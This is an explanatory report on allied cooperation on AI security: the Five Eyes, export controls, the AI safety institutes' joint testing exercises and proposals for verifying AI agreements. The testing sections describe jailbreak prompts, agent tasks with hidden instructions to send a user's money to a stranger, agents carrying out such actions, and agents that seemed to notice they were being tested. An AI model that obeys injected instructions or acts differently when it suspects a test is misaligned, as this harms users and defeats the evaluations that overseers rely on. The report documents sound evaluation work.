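# Allied coalitions for AI security and verification: the Five Eyes, the G7 and other partner states

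## What allied states want from each other on AI, and how intelligence alliances share secrets

Allied coalitions for AI security are groups of governments, most of them democracies, that cooperate on the dangers and strategic value of advanced artificial intelligence. The older groups include the Five Eyes and the G7. The Five Eyes is an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, with roots in the Second World War. The G7 is a standing forum of seven large industrial democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. Other groups date from 2023 or later and deal only with AI. Cooperation in all these groups centers on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these models, so most governments learn what the newest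 ones can do from foreign companies or officials.

Governments ask four different things of such a coalition:

- To share warnings of threats. Australian intelligence officers might tell London that a criminal group is using a model to hunt for flaws in hospital software.
- To test models together. British and Japanese engineers might run the same hacking exercises on a new model and compare the scores before its release.
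- To control chips and access to models. Several governments might all refuse to license sales of a certain class of AI chip to the same buyer.
- To verify commitments. If two states had promised not to train models beyond an agreed size, inspectors from each might check the other's data centres.

A coalition that does one of these well may be useless at another, because each requires different people, powers and kinds of evidence.

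Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves. The evaluator needs the model or a connection to it, and produces a measurement, such as how many exercises a particular version solved on a particular day. Verification means checking that a state or company is keeping a commitment, using evidence that does not depend on its word. It requires a commitment to check and some access to the buildings or machines where a breach would happen. An intelligence assessment is a judgement about what someone else is doing or intends to do, which analysts reach from fragments of information, many of them intercepted or stolen. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the British parliamentary body that oversees the country's spy agencies, observed in *International Partnerships* (2023) that if anyone knew the whole picture, there would be no need for intelligence services.

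If a company promises its government not to train any model above a certain size, an evaluator can test the model the company hands over without learning whether it has trained a larger one elsewhere. An intelligence agency might overhear two engineers discussing the larger model and believe them, but still be unable to share the recording with anyone. Verification would require evidence that both sides could examine, and the technical methods for producing it are at an early stage.

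Allied states have far more practice at sharing secret warnings than at the other things they want from one another on AI. The British agencies do most of this sharing through the Five Eyes, which the Intelligence and Security Committee ranked "without exception" as the most important part of their work abroad.

### How the Five Eyes grew

The alliance began as an agreement to share intercepted messages. American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, early in 1941, and the meetings that began there led to a formal agreement in March 1946, according to the BBC's *Diary reveals birth of secret UK-US spy pact*. In September 1945, President Truman had signed a memorandum letting the US Army and Navy continue, change or end the wartime collaboration, whichever best served the United States. Kim and Perlin (2019) discuss it in *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents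 Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance*. Two boards of officials, one in Washington and one in London, made the 1946 agreement. Each promised to hand over its output "without request and as a matter of routine", as quoted in Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The agreement was first called BRUSA and later UKUSA.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined the UKUSA agreement gradually, starting as junior partners. Neither Canada nor the United States liked having to ask Britain before sharing signals intelligence (information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) with each other. They settled the matter after three years of negotiation through an exchange of letters in May and June 1949, according to *CANUSA*, published by Canada's signals agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE). CSE's US counterpart, the National Security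 Agency (NSA), dates Canada's entry a year earlier, to 1948, and that of Australia and New Zealand to 1956, in its *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The three countries joined through letters and appendices rather than an accession treaty, so there is no obvious date of entry.

The fullest public text of the agreement, the NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), is a revision that American and British officials had agreed only informally by October 1956. Under it, Commonwealth countries other than Britain are neither parties to the agreement nor "third parties". Of these, only Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualified for collaboration, each after giving London formal assurances about security. The signals centre in Melbourne was still a joint British, Australian and New Zealand body, and Britain's signals agency, Government Communications Headquarters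 (GCHQ), controlled its technical work.

Membership in the group was also conditional. Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Australia in 1948, after Soviet spy scandals there, and resumed only in 1952. These dates come from an NSA anniversary history, available as Station HYPO's *Six Decades of Second Party Relations* (2025). New Zealand had no national signals agency until 1977 and made its own arrangement with the NSA in 1980. Five years later, its government barred ships carrying nuclear weapons from its ports. American officials at many levels cut back their contacts with Wellington, and the NSA reviewed what it shared, though liaison officers on both sides kept their posts. According to the same history, signals liaison between Washington and London continued through the Suez Crisis of 1956 and the Falklands War of 1982, even when the intelligence conflicted with government policy.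 An agency's anniversary history probably emphasizes periods of cooperation, although this one does record the break with Australia.

### Sharing the work of collection

Members exchange much more than finished reports. The 1950s text calls for them to share raw intercepted traffic, decrypted and translated messages, and the technical knowledge behind them "continuously, currently, and without request". The NSA text allows two kinds of exception. A party needed the other's agreement to exclude some of its output from the exchange, but it could withhold a method or technique just by notifying the other and describing it well enough to convey what was missing. CSE's *CANUSA Agreement* (1949) is looser, letting either Canada or the United States withhold whatever it considers prejudicial to its national interest.

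The drafters of the 1950s were wary of assigning each member a region of the world, as popular accounts often do. They judged it "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle to give one side sole responsibility for major tasks, and chose instead to exchange proposals for eliminating duplication. The members specialised anyway, mostly by habit. NSA officials reviewing the relationship with GCHQ in 1985 found that much of the division of effort had grown out of personal contact, with no formal document behind it. According to a 1997 background paper for President Clinton, a part of GCHQ whose name is blacked out existed "solely to satisfy NSA tasking". Kim and Perlin read this as a sign of outright outsourcing.

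A smaller partner gains capability from this arrangement but also comes to depend on its allies. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that its partnerships brought "a level of technical capability far beyond what the UK could afford alone". But when allies divide the labour, one country's budget decisions affect the others. The University of Toronto's *The Canadian-British SIGINT Communications Conference 1949-50 (London)* describes how Canadian officials already felt this in 1949, when policy and spending choices in London had consequences for Ottawa, and vice versa.

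The agencies also lend each other staff. Liaison officers represent their own government at the partner's headquarters, while "integrees" work under the host's command. In practice the roles can blur. One American liaison officer complained in an undated memorandum that some British integrees were lobbying for GCHQ, and that GCHQ had pushed to place one in a post where they could see operations the Americans did not share. The systems have merged so far that readers of a report seldom know which country obtained the material, according to The National Interest's *After 75 Years, the Five Eyes Intelligence Alliance Remains a Mystery*.

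### The third-party rule

Sharing this openly within the group depends on strict limits on passing intelligence to outsiders. Under the third-party rule, a government that receives intelligence from a partner may not pass it on without that partner's consent. Agreements containing the rule are rarely public, but the State Department released one, the 1961 General Security Agreement between the United States and Britain, after a lawsuit by the campaign group Privacy International and a clinic at Yale Law School. According to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018), the agreement requires the recipient to get approval before releasing information to a third government, protect the information about as well as the sender does, and use it only for the purpose given.

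A similar rule applied within the alliance. Under the UKUSA text of the 1950s, neither the United States nor Britain could pass the other's material to Canada, Australia or New Zealand without consent, unless they had agreed otherwise.

Governments defend the rule by arguing that nobody would share intelligence without it. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case before the European Court of Human Rights, one government argued that states might refuse to transfer information if they could not rely on the recipient to keep it confidential. The rule also lets a sender keep material away from a service that might abuse it. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence that reached the United States, and American officials then detained Arar and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured.

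The third-party rule makes oversight harder. Some governments count their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's permission to read intelligence that its own country's agencies received. The EU report *Surveillance by intelligence services* describes the rule as the dominant principle of international cooperation and also as a limit on oversight. Agencies guard these relationships even when they don't invoke the rule. When Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee began its inquiry into partnerships, the heads of the British agencies asked it to cut the scope significantly, and the committee had to repeat its request before it got the full evidence.

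Security clearances further limit who can read shared secrets. The Canadian–American letters of 1949 barred each side from revealing even the existence of the arrangement to anyone without both a formal security briefing and an official need to know. Companies can gain access as contractors. The 1961 agreement let the US government send classified material directly to a British-owned firm in the United States if the firm held a reciprocal clearance. Firms controlled by a third country were ineligible, except in particular cases.

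The Five Eyes also work with other states. NSA documents that Swedish television published in 2013 describe a fourteen-member group, SIGINT Seniors Europe, made up of the five and nine European states. There are also many bilateral relationships, and a government may have several with the same country. Each British agency manages its own, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, sometimes deals with a different foreign body than the rest of GCHQ does. A partner outside the five therefore receives what a particular agency chooses to release to it for a particular purpose.

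### One warning, from interception to release

Suppose the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's interception agency, picks up messages in which a criminal group discusses a frontier model that has written working attack code for power station control software. One intended victim is a utility in Japan, a G7 member outside the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes' current rules for sharing intelligence are secret, but the declassified ones, most of them decades old, show where a warning could fail to reach Japan.

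The intercept would normally go to the NSA and GCHQ without anyone asking for it. But the 1950s arrangements allowed the Australian and American agencies each to withhold material at their discretion in special circumstances. Australia might never share the warning if it feared losing the source of the messages.

If it does leave, an American analyst might match the group to a separate US source and write a single report from both, which then has two owners. American officials may mark the report NOFORN, meaning not releasable to foreign nationals. Corbett and Danoy (2022), in *Beyond NOFORN*, urged the US to stop applying this restriction to Five Eyes representatives who work inside American agencies. At the time, the marking could prevent an Australian officer in Maryland from seeing a report that began with Australian interception. NSA policy likewise limits partner staff to data marked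 as releasable to their country.

If someone proposes sharing the report with Japan, the United States and Australia each need the other's consent to release the part the other supplied. Under the older text, the American and British boards had to approve third-party recipients jointly. A single refusal blocks the release or sends the report back for rewriting. Officials would then remove whatever might expose the source. A declassified NSA paper from the 1950s uses the word "sterilization" for such treatment of raw traffic, and lists it among the technical problems to discuss with GCHQ before a third-party arrangement took effect. Japan might then learn only that criminals are using AI against power-station software, which is accurate and safe to release but of little use to an engineer who needs to know which flaw to repair.

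Each of these desks adds delay, even when everyone is willing to share. Byman's *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (2025) lists obstacles including a lack of trust, a US release system that puts security ahead of sharing, technical barriers and too few staff.

The same limits apply when the warning reaches Tokyo. The ministry that receives it would want to tell the utility, whose engineers may hold no clearance, and perhaps the company that runs the model, which could close the attackers' accounts. If the release came with terms like those of 1961, the ministry could use the information only for the stated purpose. The UKUSA text also bars either board from giving intercept-derived information to anyone who will exploit it commercially, unless the other board consents. An official would have to decide whether that clause covered a developer shutting out criminals,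 which is hardly the case its drafters had in mind. Even if the warning got through, it would be only an assessment, because no one in the chain has tested whether the model can write such code.

### Why the alliance has no inspectors

UKUSA has no headquarters that could have hurried the warning along. It is an arrangement between intelligence authorities, who have deliberately kept it loose. The officials who revised it in 1956 agreed not to "over-formalise" technical matters and to keep settling them through signals and letters exchanged directly between the directors of the NSA and GCHQ. Either side could end the agreement at any time by giving notice. In 1993 an internal NSA review found that no single document described the exchange in enough detail to serve as the agreement, and that listing everything the two agencies shared would take too many hours of work. A central secretariat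 would have given more people access to every member's secrets, and senior liaison officers already carried the messages.

The alliance has no inspectors because its members promised little that could be inspected. They agreed to share what they learned about other countries, but promised little about themselves beyond handling secrets carefully. The agreement covers foreign communications, and the NSA text defines a "foreign country" as any country except the United States and the members of the Commonwealth. Newsday describes the pact as a deal not to spy on one another. The alliance is therefore poorly suited to helping an ally check whether an American AI company is keeping its commitments, though it may be good at watching a rival's companies.

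The published texts bind intelligence authorities and also do not give the five states joint power to demand a model from a company, enter a data centre or halt a release. Any such power belongs to each government under its own law. The nearest thing to a common supervisory body is the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC), where the national watchdogs of the spy agencies meet. Its charter leaves each watchdog within its own legal limits, and members need clearances to attend. At their 2025 meeting, they compared national approaches to overseeing AI (FIORC, 2025).

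### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Denying technology to a rival takes a different kind of institution, and Western states have built two. One, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), dates from 1949 and restricted exports to the Soviet Union and its allies. It kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and worked by informal consensus, which gave each member a veto over the others' sales. The veto made CoCom's rules strict, but members applied the lists unevenly, and *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, notes criticism of its weak enforcement.

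With the Cold War over, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to dissolve CoCom, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the body that replaced it. Talks on a replacement had already run for a year by then, but the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997) reports that the group, which had grown to 28 countries, settled the principles only in September 1995 and adopted its founding document in July 1996. No common regime was in force for more than two years after CoCom ended. Controls continued during that time because each old member had agreed to keep applying its restrictions at home, as NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains.

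Wassenaar was a weaker instrument because so many states had to agree to it. The Arms Control Association describes it as a voluntary arrangement of 42 members that names no target country and gives no member a veto over another's exports. Members exchange information and file reports on transfers twice a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (2023). Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, a principle known as "national discretion".

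In the mid to late 1990s, the US government refused nearly half of the licence applications to export machine tools to China, while European governments approved almost all of theirs, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*. The magazine represented an industry that was losing orders, and the refusal rates alone do not show that the US and European applications were alike. Still, its complaint describes a real weakness in allied export controls. If one government refuses a licence and an ally grants one, the buyer still gets the machine, and only the manufacturer in the refusing country loses.

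The veto over individual sales is gone, but Wassenaar's members, who include Russia, can still change the common lists only by consensus. A new kind of chip can therefore be on the market long before it is listed. For years, national controls in allied countries lagged too, because many governments had limited them largely or entirely to items on the lists of Wassenaar and the three regimes that cover missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons. Wolf and Weinstein saw this beginning to change. They wrote that, for the first time since the Cold War, American allies had together amended their export control laws against a major authoritarian power and gone beyond what the regimes required.

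## Government institutes begin to test AI models together, 2023 to early 2026

Allied governments had almost no experience testing AI models together when Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU took part. That month Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Japan and Singapore soon founded their own, and the EU set up an AI Office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council. The British and American bodies have since become the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

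### From a memorandum to a network

The first formal link was between the United Kingdom and the United States, which signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that it would take effect immediately. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and explore staff exchanges. They would also share information about all their activities, as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allowed.

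An institute usually sees an unreleased model only under a contract with the developer, who can ask it to keep the results from other governments. This works much like the third-party rule, with the company in the role of the agency that supplied the intelligence. The two institutes still did some joint work under such agreements. In November and December 2024, they published tests of two models they had examined before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

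A wider group formed at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), declaring a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They promised very little, listing only steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and they qualified several of these with "where appropriate".

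The network launched six months later in San Francisco, on 20 and 21 November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its members agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. The launch came with more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices, according to a fact sheet from NIST (2024), the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The announcement included no separate budget for joint testing, so each institute presumably paid for its own share.

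### Who belongs, and how a state gets in

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Four of the Five Eyes countries belong (all but New Zealand), as do five of the G7. The other two G7 countries, Germany and Italy, take part only through the EU, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. China attended the Bletchley summit but is not a member.

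Neither the Seoul statement nor the San Francisco announcement sets out a procedure for joining. The founders left governance and structure for discussion at the first meeting, and the ten members were still the same in 2026, so there are no later admissions from which to infer the criteria. In practice, a member needs a public body that can do the work and an invitation from the governments already involved, nearly all of which had signed in Seoul. The network's mission statement describes its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices" that facilitate AI safety and evaluation (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

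The wording about mandated offices allows the EU to join through its AI Office, although it is not a state and has no body called a safety institute. By April 2024 the Office had agreed with the American institute to develop evaluation tools together. France is also a member in its own right because it has its own institute, so it is represented both directly and through the EU, while Germany is represented only through the EU.

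Kenya's membership is harder to explain from the documents, because it did not sign the Statement of Intent. Its minister did join the AI Seoul Summit's broader *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) the next day, but so did Nigeria, Rwanda and others that never entered the Network. InterMEDIA, a journal of media and regulatory policy, credits Kenyan diplomacy. Kenya had appointed a technology envoy, Philip Thigo, to represent it in bodies where most African states have no seat, and he was already one of six Africans on the UN's advisory body on AI. The founders also had a reason to want an African member. They had made inclusion one of their four priorities and included linguistic diversity in their mission, yet every other member was a rich country or, in the EU's case, a group of mostly rich ones. Kenya was the only African state at the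 launch, as KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported, and every joint test since has included Kiswahili.

### One model, three scores

The Network's first joint test took place in October and November 2024, just before the launch. Teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. Its developer, Meta, had published its numerical parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could run it. The teams used three public benchmarks (standard sets of questions with a scoring rule): school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, and a general knowledge test in fourteen languages. They knew that models had largely mastered the first two, but they wanted to learn whether all three institutes would get the same scores when they gave the same model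 the same questions.

At first they did not. The scores come from the account that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published at the launch.

| Team | Mathematics (GSM8K), % exactly right | Reading (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. One was the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) the model could write. If the limit is too low, the model is cut off before it gives an answer. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final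 answer out of the model's reply. If the correct answer is 1,200 and the model writes "The total is 1,200 dollars over 3 days", a program that collects the last number will record 3 and mark a correct solution wrong.

After the teams aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points to 96.2, although the model was the same. The British and American results still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than the stated margins of error could explain.

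The reading scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, so debugging could not have removed the gap. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), so it rises when an answer includes the right words and falls when it adds wrong ones. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, while the Singaporean team gave it basic instructions and four examples. The American team gave no examples, but let the model reason first and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one.

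All three results are correct. The American figure is closer to what the model can do when a skilled person gets the best out of it, a process evaluators call elicitation, and the British figure is closer to what someone would see by simply asking. The difference would matter a great deal if governments attached consequences to a score. If they had agreed that any model scoring above 80 needed extra safeguards, Llama would have needed them under the American result but not under the British or Singaporean ones. The more strenuous method is probably right for testing dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker will also work to get the most out of the model.

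The three institutes concluded that evaluators should record every setting. They discussed registering a test's design in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. They also suggested reporting the spread of scores across prompting methods instead of a single number. Only the Americans ran the test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the examples of reasoning it had received were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

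### Ten languages and a machine judge

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, took up this problem of language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. This time the institutes tested safeguards, the training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests. They put about 700 prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Only part of the set was available in Cantonese and some other languages.

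Singapore's institute ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software. Japan and Australia independently reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up affected the results. A third model then judged every reply, and native speakers from the institutes checked its judgements.

Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points, and were weakest against jailbreaking. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some of the other languages.

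The automatic judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese replies, 15 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin, but on 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, and the judge passed the reply because of the warning. One prompt asked how to run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage. The judge passed this reply, but the human annotator failed it. Two governments that relied on the same judge could therefore get trustworthy scores in one language and misleading ones in another.

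National laws also differ, which better software can't change. The Canadian team translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but assessed the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tried to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so supplying the poem there would not have infringed it.

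The main figures come from a single run per language, and most languages had few annotators. Vij and colleagues treated the figures as indicative and emphasized the lessons about method, such as adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally.

### Agents, fraud and hacking exercises

By the time the Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, the institutes had moved on to testing AI agents, models that can use software tools and take a series of actions to finish a task. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the exercise the largest the members had run.

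The fraud and leaks strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked an agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no real money could move. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges, and people again made the final judgements. The better agent behaved safely in 46 per cent of tasks on average and the weaker one in 23 per cent. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different and an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or carrying it out badly. The judge models also disagreed with the humans more often than in the second exercise, one in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent.

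The Farsi results show that a safety score can mislead. When an innocent request contained a hidden malicious instruction, both agents did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian annotators concluded that the agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi, so they often started the harmful action but failed to complete it. The annotators expect such models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity for an official application while advising that such "simulations" be used responsibly, so it is unclear what it would have done if it had believed the task was real.

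In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on 119 practice break-ins, 40 of them at a professional level. Each institute started from common settings and changed one thing at a time to see which choices affected the scores. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Most of the other choices had little effect, and neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools made a significant difference.

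High temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model's performance and left the other's almost unaffected. The statistical analysis and the closing summary differ on which model was affected. One model ran out of tokens on about 81 per cent of the professional-level tasks it failed, but doubling its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens brought almost no further successes because it had been repeating unproductive steps.

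Chance also affected the results. Each model tried every task ten times, and on about half of the easier tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. An institute that ran each task once could easily have ranked the models differently from another institute. The results grew steadier over the first five attempts and hardly at all after that, so five may be enough. Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few tasks before a full test and setting the token limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. They also advise checking that every task can be solved, since the models had run into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They add that more capable models might respond differently, and by late 2026 frontier models were far more capable than these. The scores from all three exercises are now out of date, but the reasons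 testers disagreed still apply.

### Who ran the models

A government that takes part in a joint test does not necessarily learn to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of what each member did in all three exercises. In each one, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises. France and South Korea ran variations in the third, where France tried a different model and a rewritten prompt for the judge. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs in any of the three.

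Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise its staff assessed the Kiswahili replies, and in the third they wrote ten new fraud tasks on phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own rules. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors were those with the least control over the tests. Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator is independent only if it can choose its methods, run and repeat its own tests, and keep doing so over time. By that standard, taking part in the Network gives members knowledge and credit but does not make them independent.

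The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Canada is rich and has plenty of AI researchers, so poverty does not explain its position. Testing in its two languages required native speakers more than a second set of computers. Sharing out the work is a sensible reason to have a network, but it leaves the smaller members dependent on their partners, much as in the Five Eyes. If Singapore or Britain stopped running tests, several members might be unable to continue the ones they had helped to design.

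The American role shrank over the same period. The US institute co-led the pilot. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the second exercise, but the final report lists no American body among those that conducted that exercise. It took no part in the third, although the cybersecurity strand used a version of the harder benchmark that CAISI, the US institute, had built. Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025.

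### A new name and a list of good practices

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Britain took on a new role as Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and linked it to public trust and the adoption of AI.

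The American account had a different emphasis. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI's purpose in the Network is to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will keep advocating for US interests there. Both governments could support measurement, whatever they thought of safety as a goal. The new name also fits the institutes' work since the pilot, which was mostly studying how to test.

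*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in February 2026, sets out what the members agreed on. Several points follow directly from the joint exercises. Evaluators should decide beforehand what a test is for, and therefore whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Disagreement over this choice was behind the three reading scores. Evaluators should also publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, read transcripts to catch faults, state how uncertain their results are and take account of languages and cultures. The members also want each evaluation reported separately, with headline findings that a policymaker can follow.

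No one is likely to object to any of this. The questions they left open are more revealing:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm? Some outside testers insist on one, but plenty of useful tests measure only ability.
- With limited money, people and time, what should evaluators test first, and how hard should they try to draw out a model's best performance?
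- Which details should they share? Publishing a method lets others check it, but may also help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, with its tools and safeguards, as opposed to the model inside it?

Sharing is the hardest of these for a coalition. Scientists check one another's work by publishing everything, which works for tests of school mathematics. But when a test measures whether a model can help to build a biological weapon, the questions themselves may be dangerous. Institutes that want to compare such tests need a confidential way to exchange them, with rules on who may see what. Intelligence agencies have such rules, but the Network was set up as a forum for technical experts. In July 2026 its members completed their first guidance document on best practice, which was again about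 method.

### No power to demand a model

The Network aligns its members' testing methods, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or a member to share one. Its founding texts state intentions, and any legal power to demand access stays with the member governments, as in the Five Eyes. All the models named in the reports on its three published exercises were open-weight, so the institutes needed no one's permission to run them. The third exercise also included an unnamed closed model. None of the three exercises tested a model before its release.

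The institutes also kept the most sensitive subjects out of their joint tests. On the day it launched the Network, the US government announced a domestic task force to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. Its members included the American institute, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Energy. Of these four dangers, only cybersecurity has appeared in a published joint exercise, and only with public practice tasks.

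So the Network would have been of limited use to the Japanese officials who received a vague warning that criminals were using a frontier model against power stations. Japan's institute could learn from its partners how to run a hacking test and try it on the version of the model that anyone can buy. To find out what the model can do with its safeguards removed, the institute would have to ask the developer, which could refuse.

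### The cyber agencies' separate track

In November 2023, while the institutes were still being set up, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with agencies from sixteen other countries. Every Five Eyes and G7 country took part in its own right, including New Zealand, Germany and Italy, as did other states such as Chile, Nigeria and Poland.

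The guidelines treat an AI system as software that someone may attack. They cover its design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. A company following them would consider likely attacks before choosing a model, check where its data and components came from, protect the model's parameters from theft and watch for suspicious inputs once the system was running. The cyber agencies were concerned with attacks on AI systems, whereas an AI institute might test whether a model can help a criminal hack a hospital.

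Smaller groups of the same agencies followed with more detailed advice. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center and cyber agencies from all the Five Eyes countries published guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others. In May 2025 American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The agencies could agree on these documents quickly because their officials had exchanged warnings about hackers for years and did not need access to a company's model to write them. The advice is voluntary, and the 2023 guidelines created no procedure for checking whether a developer had followed it.

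## How one state could verify another's AI development

None of the groups described so far can check whether an AI developer in another country is keeping a promise. Researchers have worked out, mostly on paper, how a state could do this, and most of the detail is in three long reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into six layers. Most of that team works at RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) examines which agreements states could verify now and which would need years of preparation.

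All three reports plan for a hard case, in which rivals such as the United States and China may each use the full resources of a government to cheat. They also recommend that verifiers watch compute. A developer can copy an algorithm or a dataset onto a drive without leaving a trace, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity.

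### What a state would declare

Under the verification scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, any organisation with thousands of high-end AI chips would first declare, in confidence, which clusters it owns and what it ran on them. The declaration of use would include the models' weights (numerical parameters), training data and code. Smaller users would declare nothing, which spares universities and small firms but leaves small-scale misuse outside the scheme.

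The verifier, which could be another government or an international body, would then have four claims to check:

- The declared work happened as declared.
- The declared work follows the rules, for example because the model passed an agreed safety test.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large set of undeclared chips.

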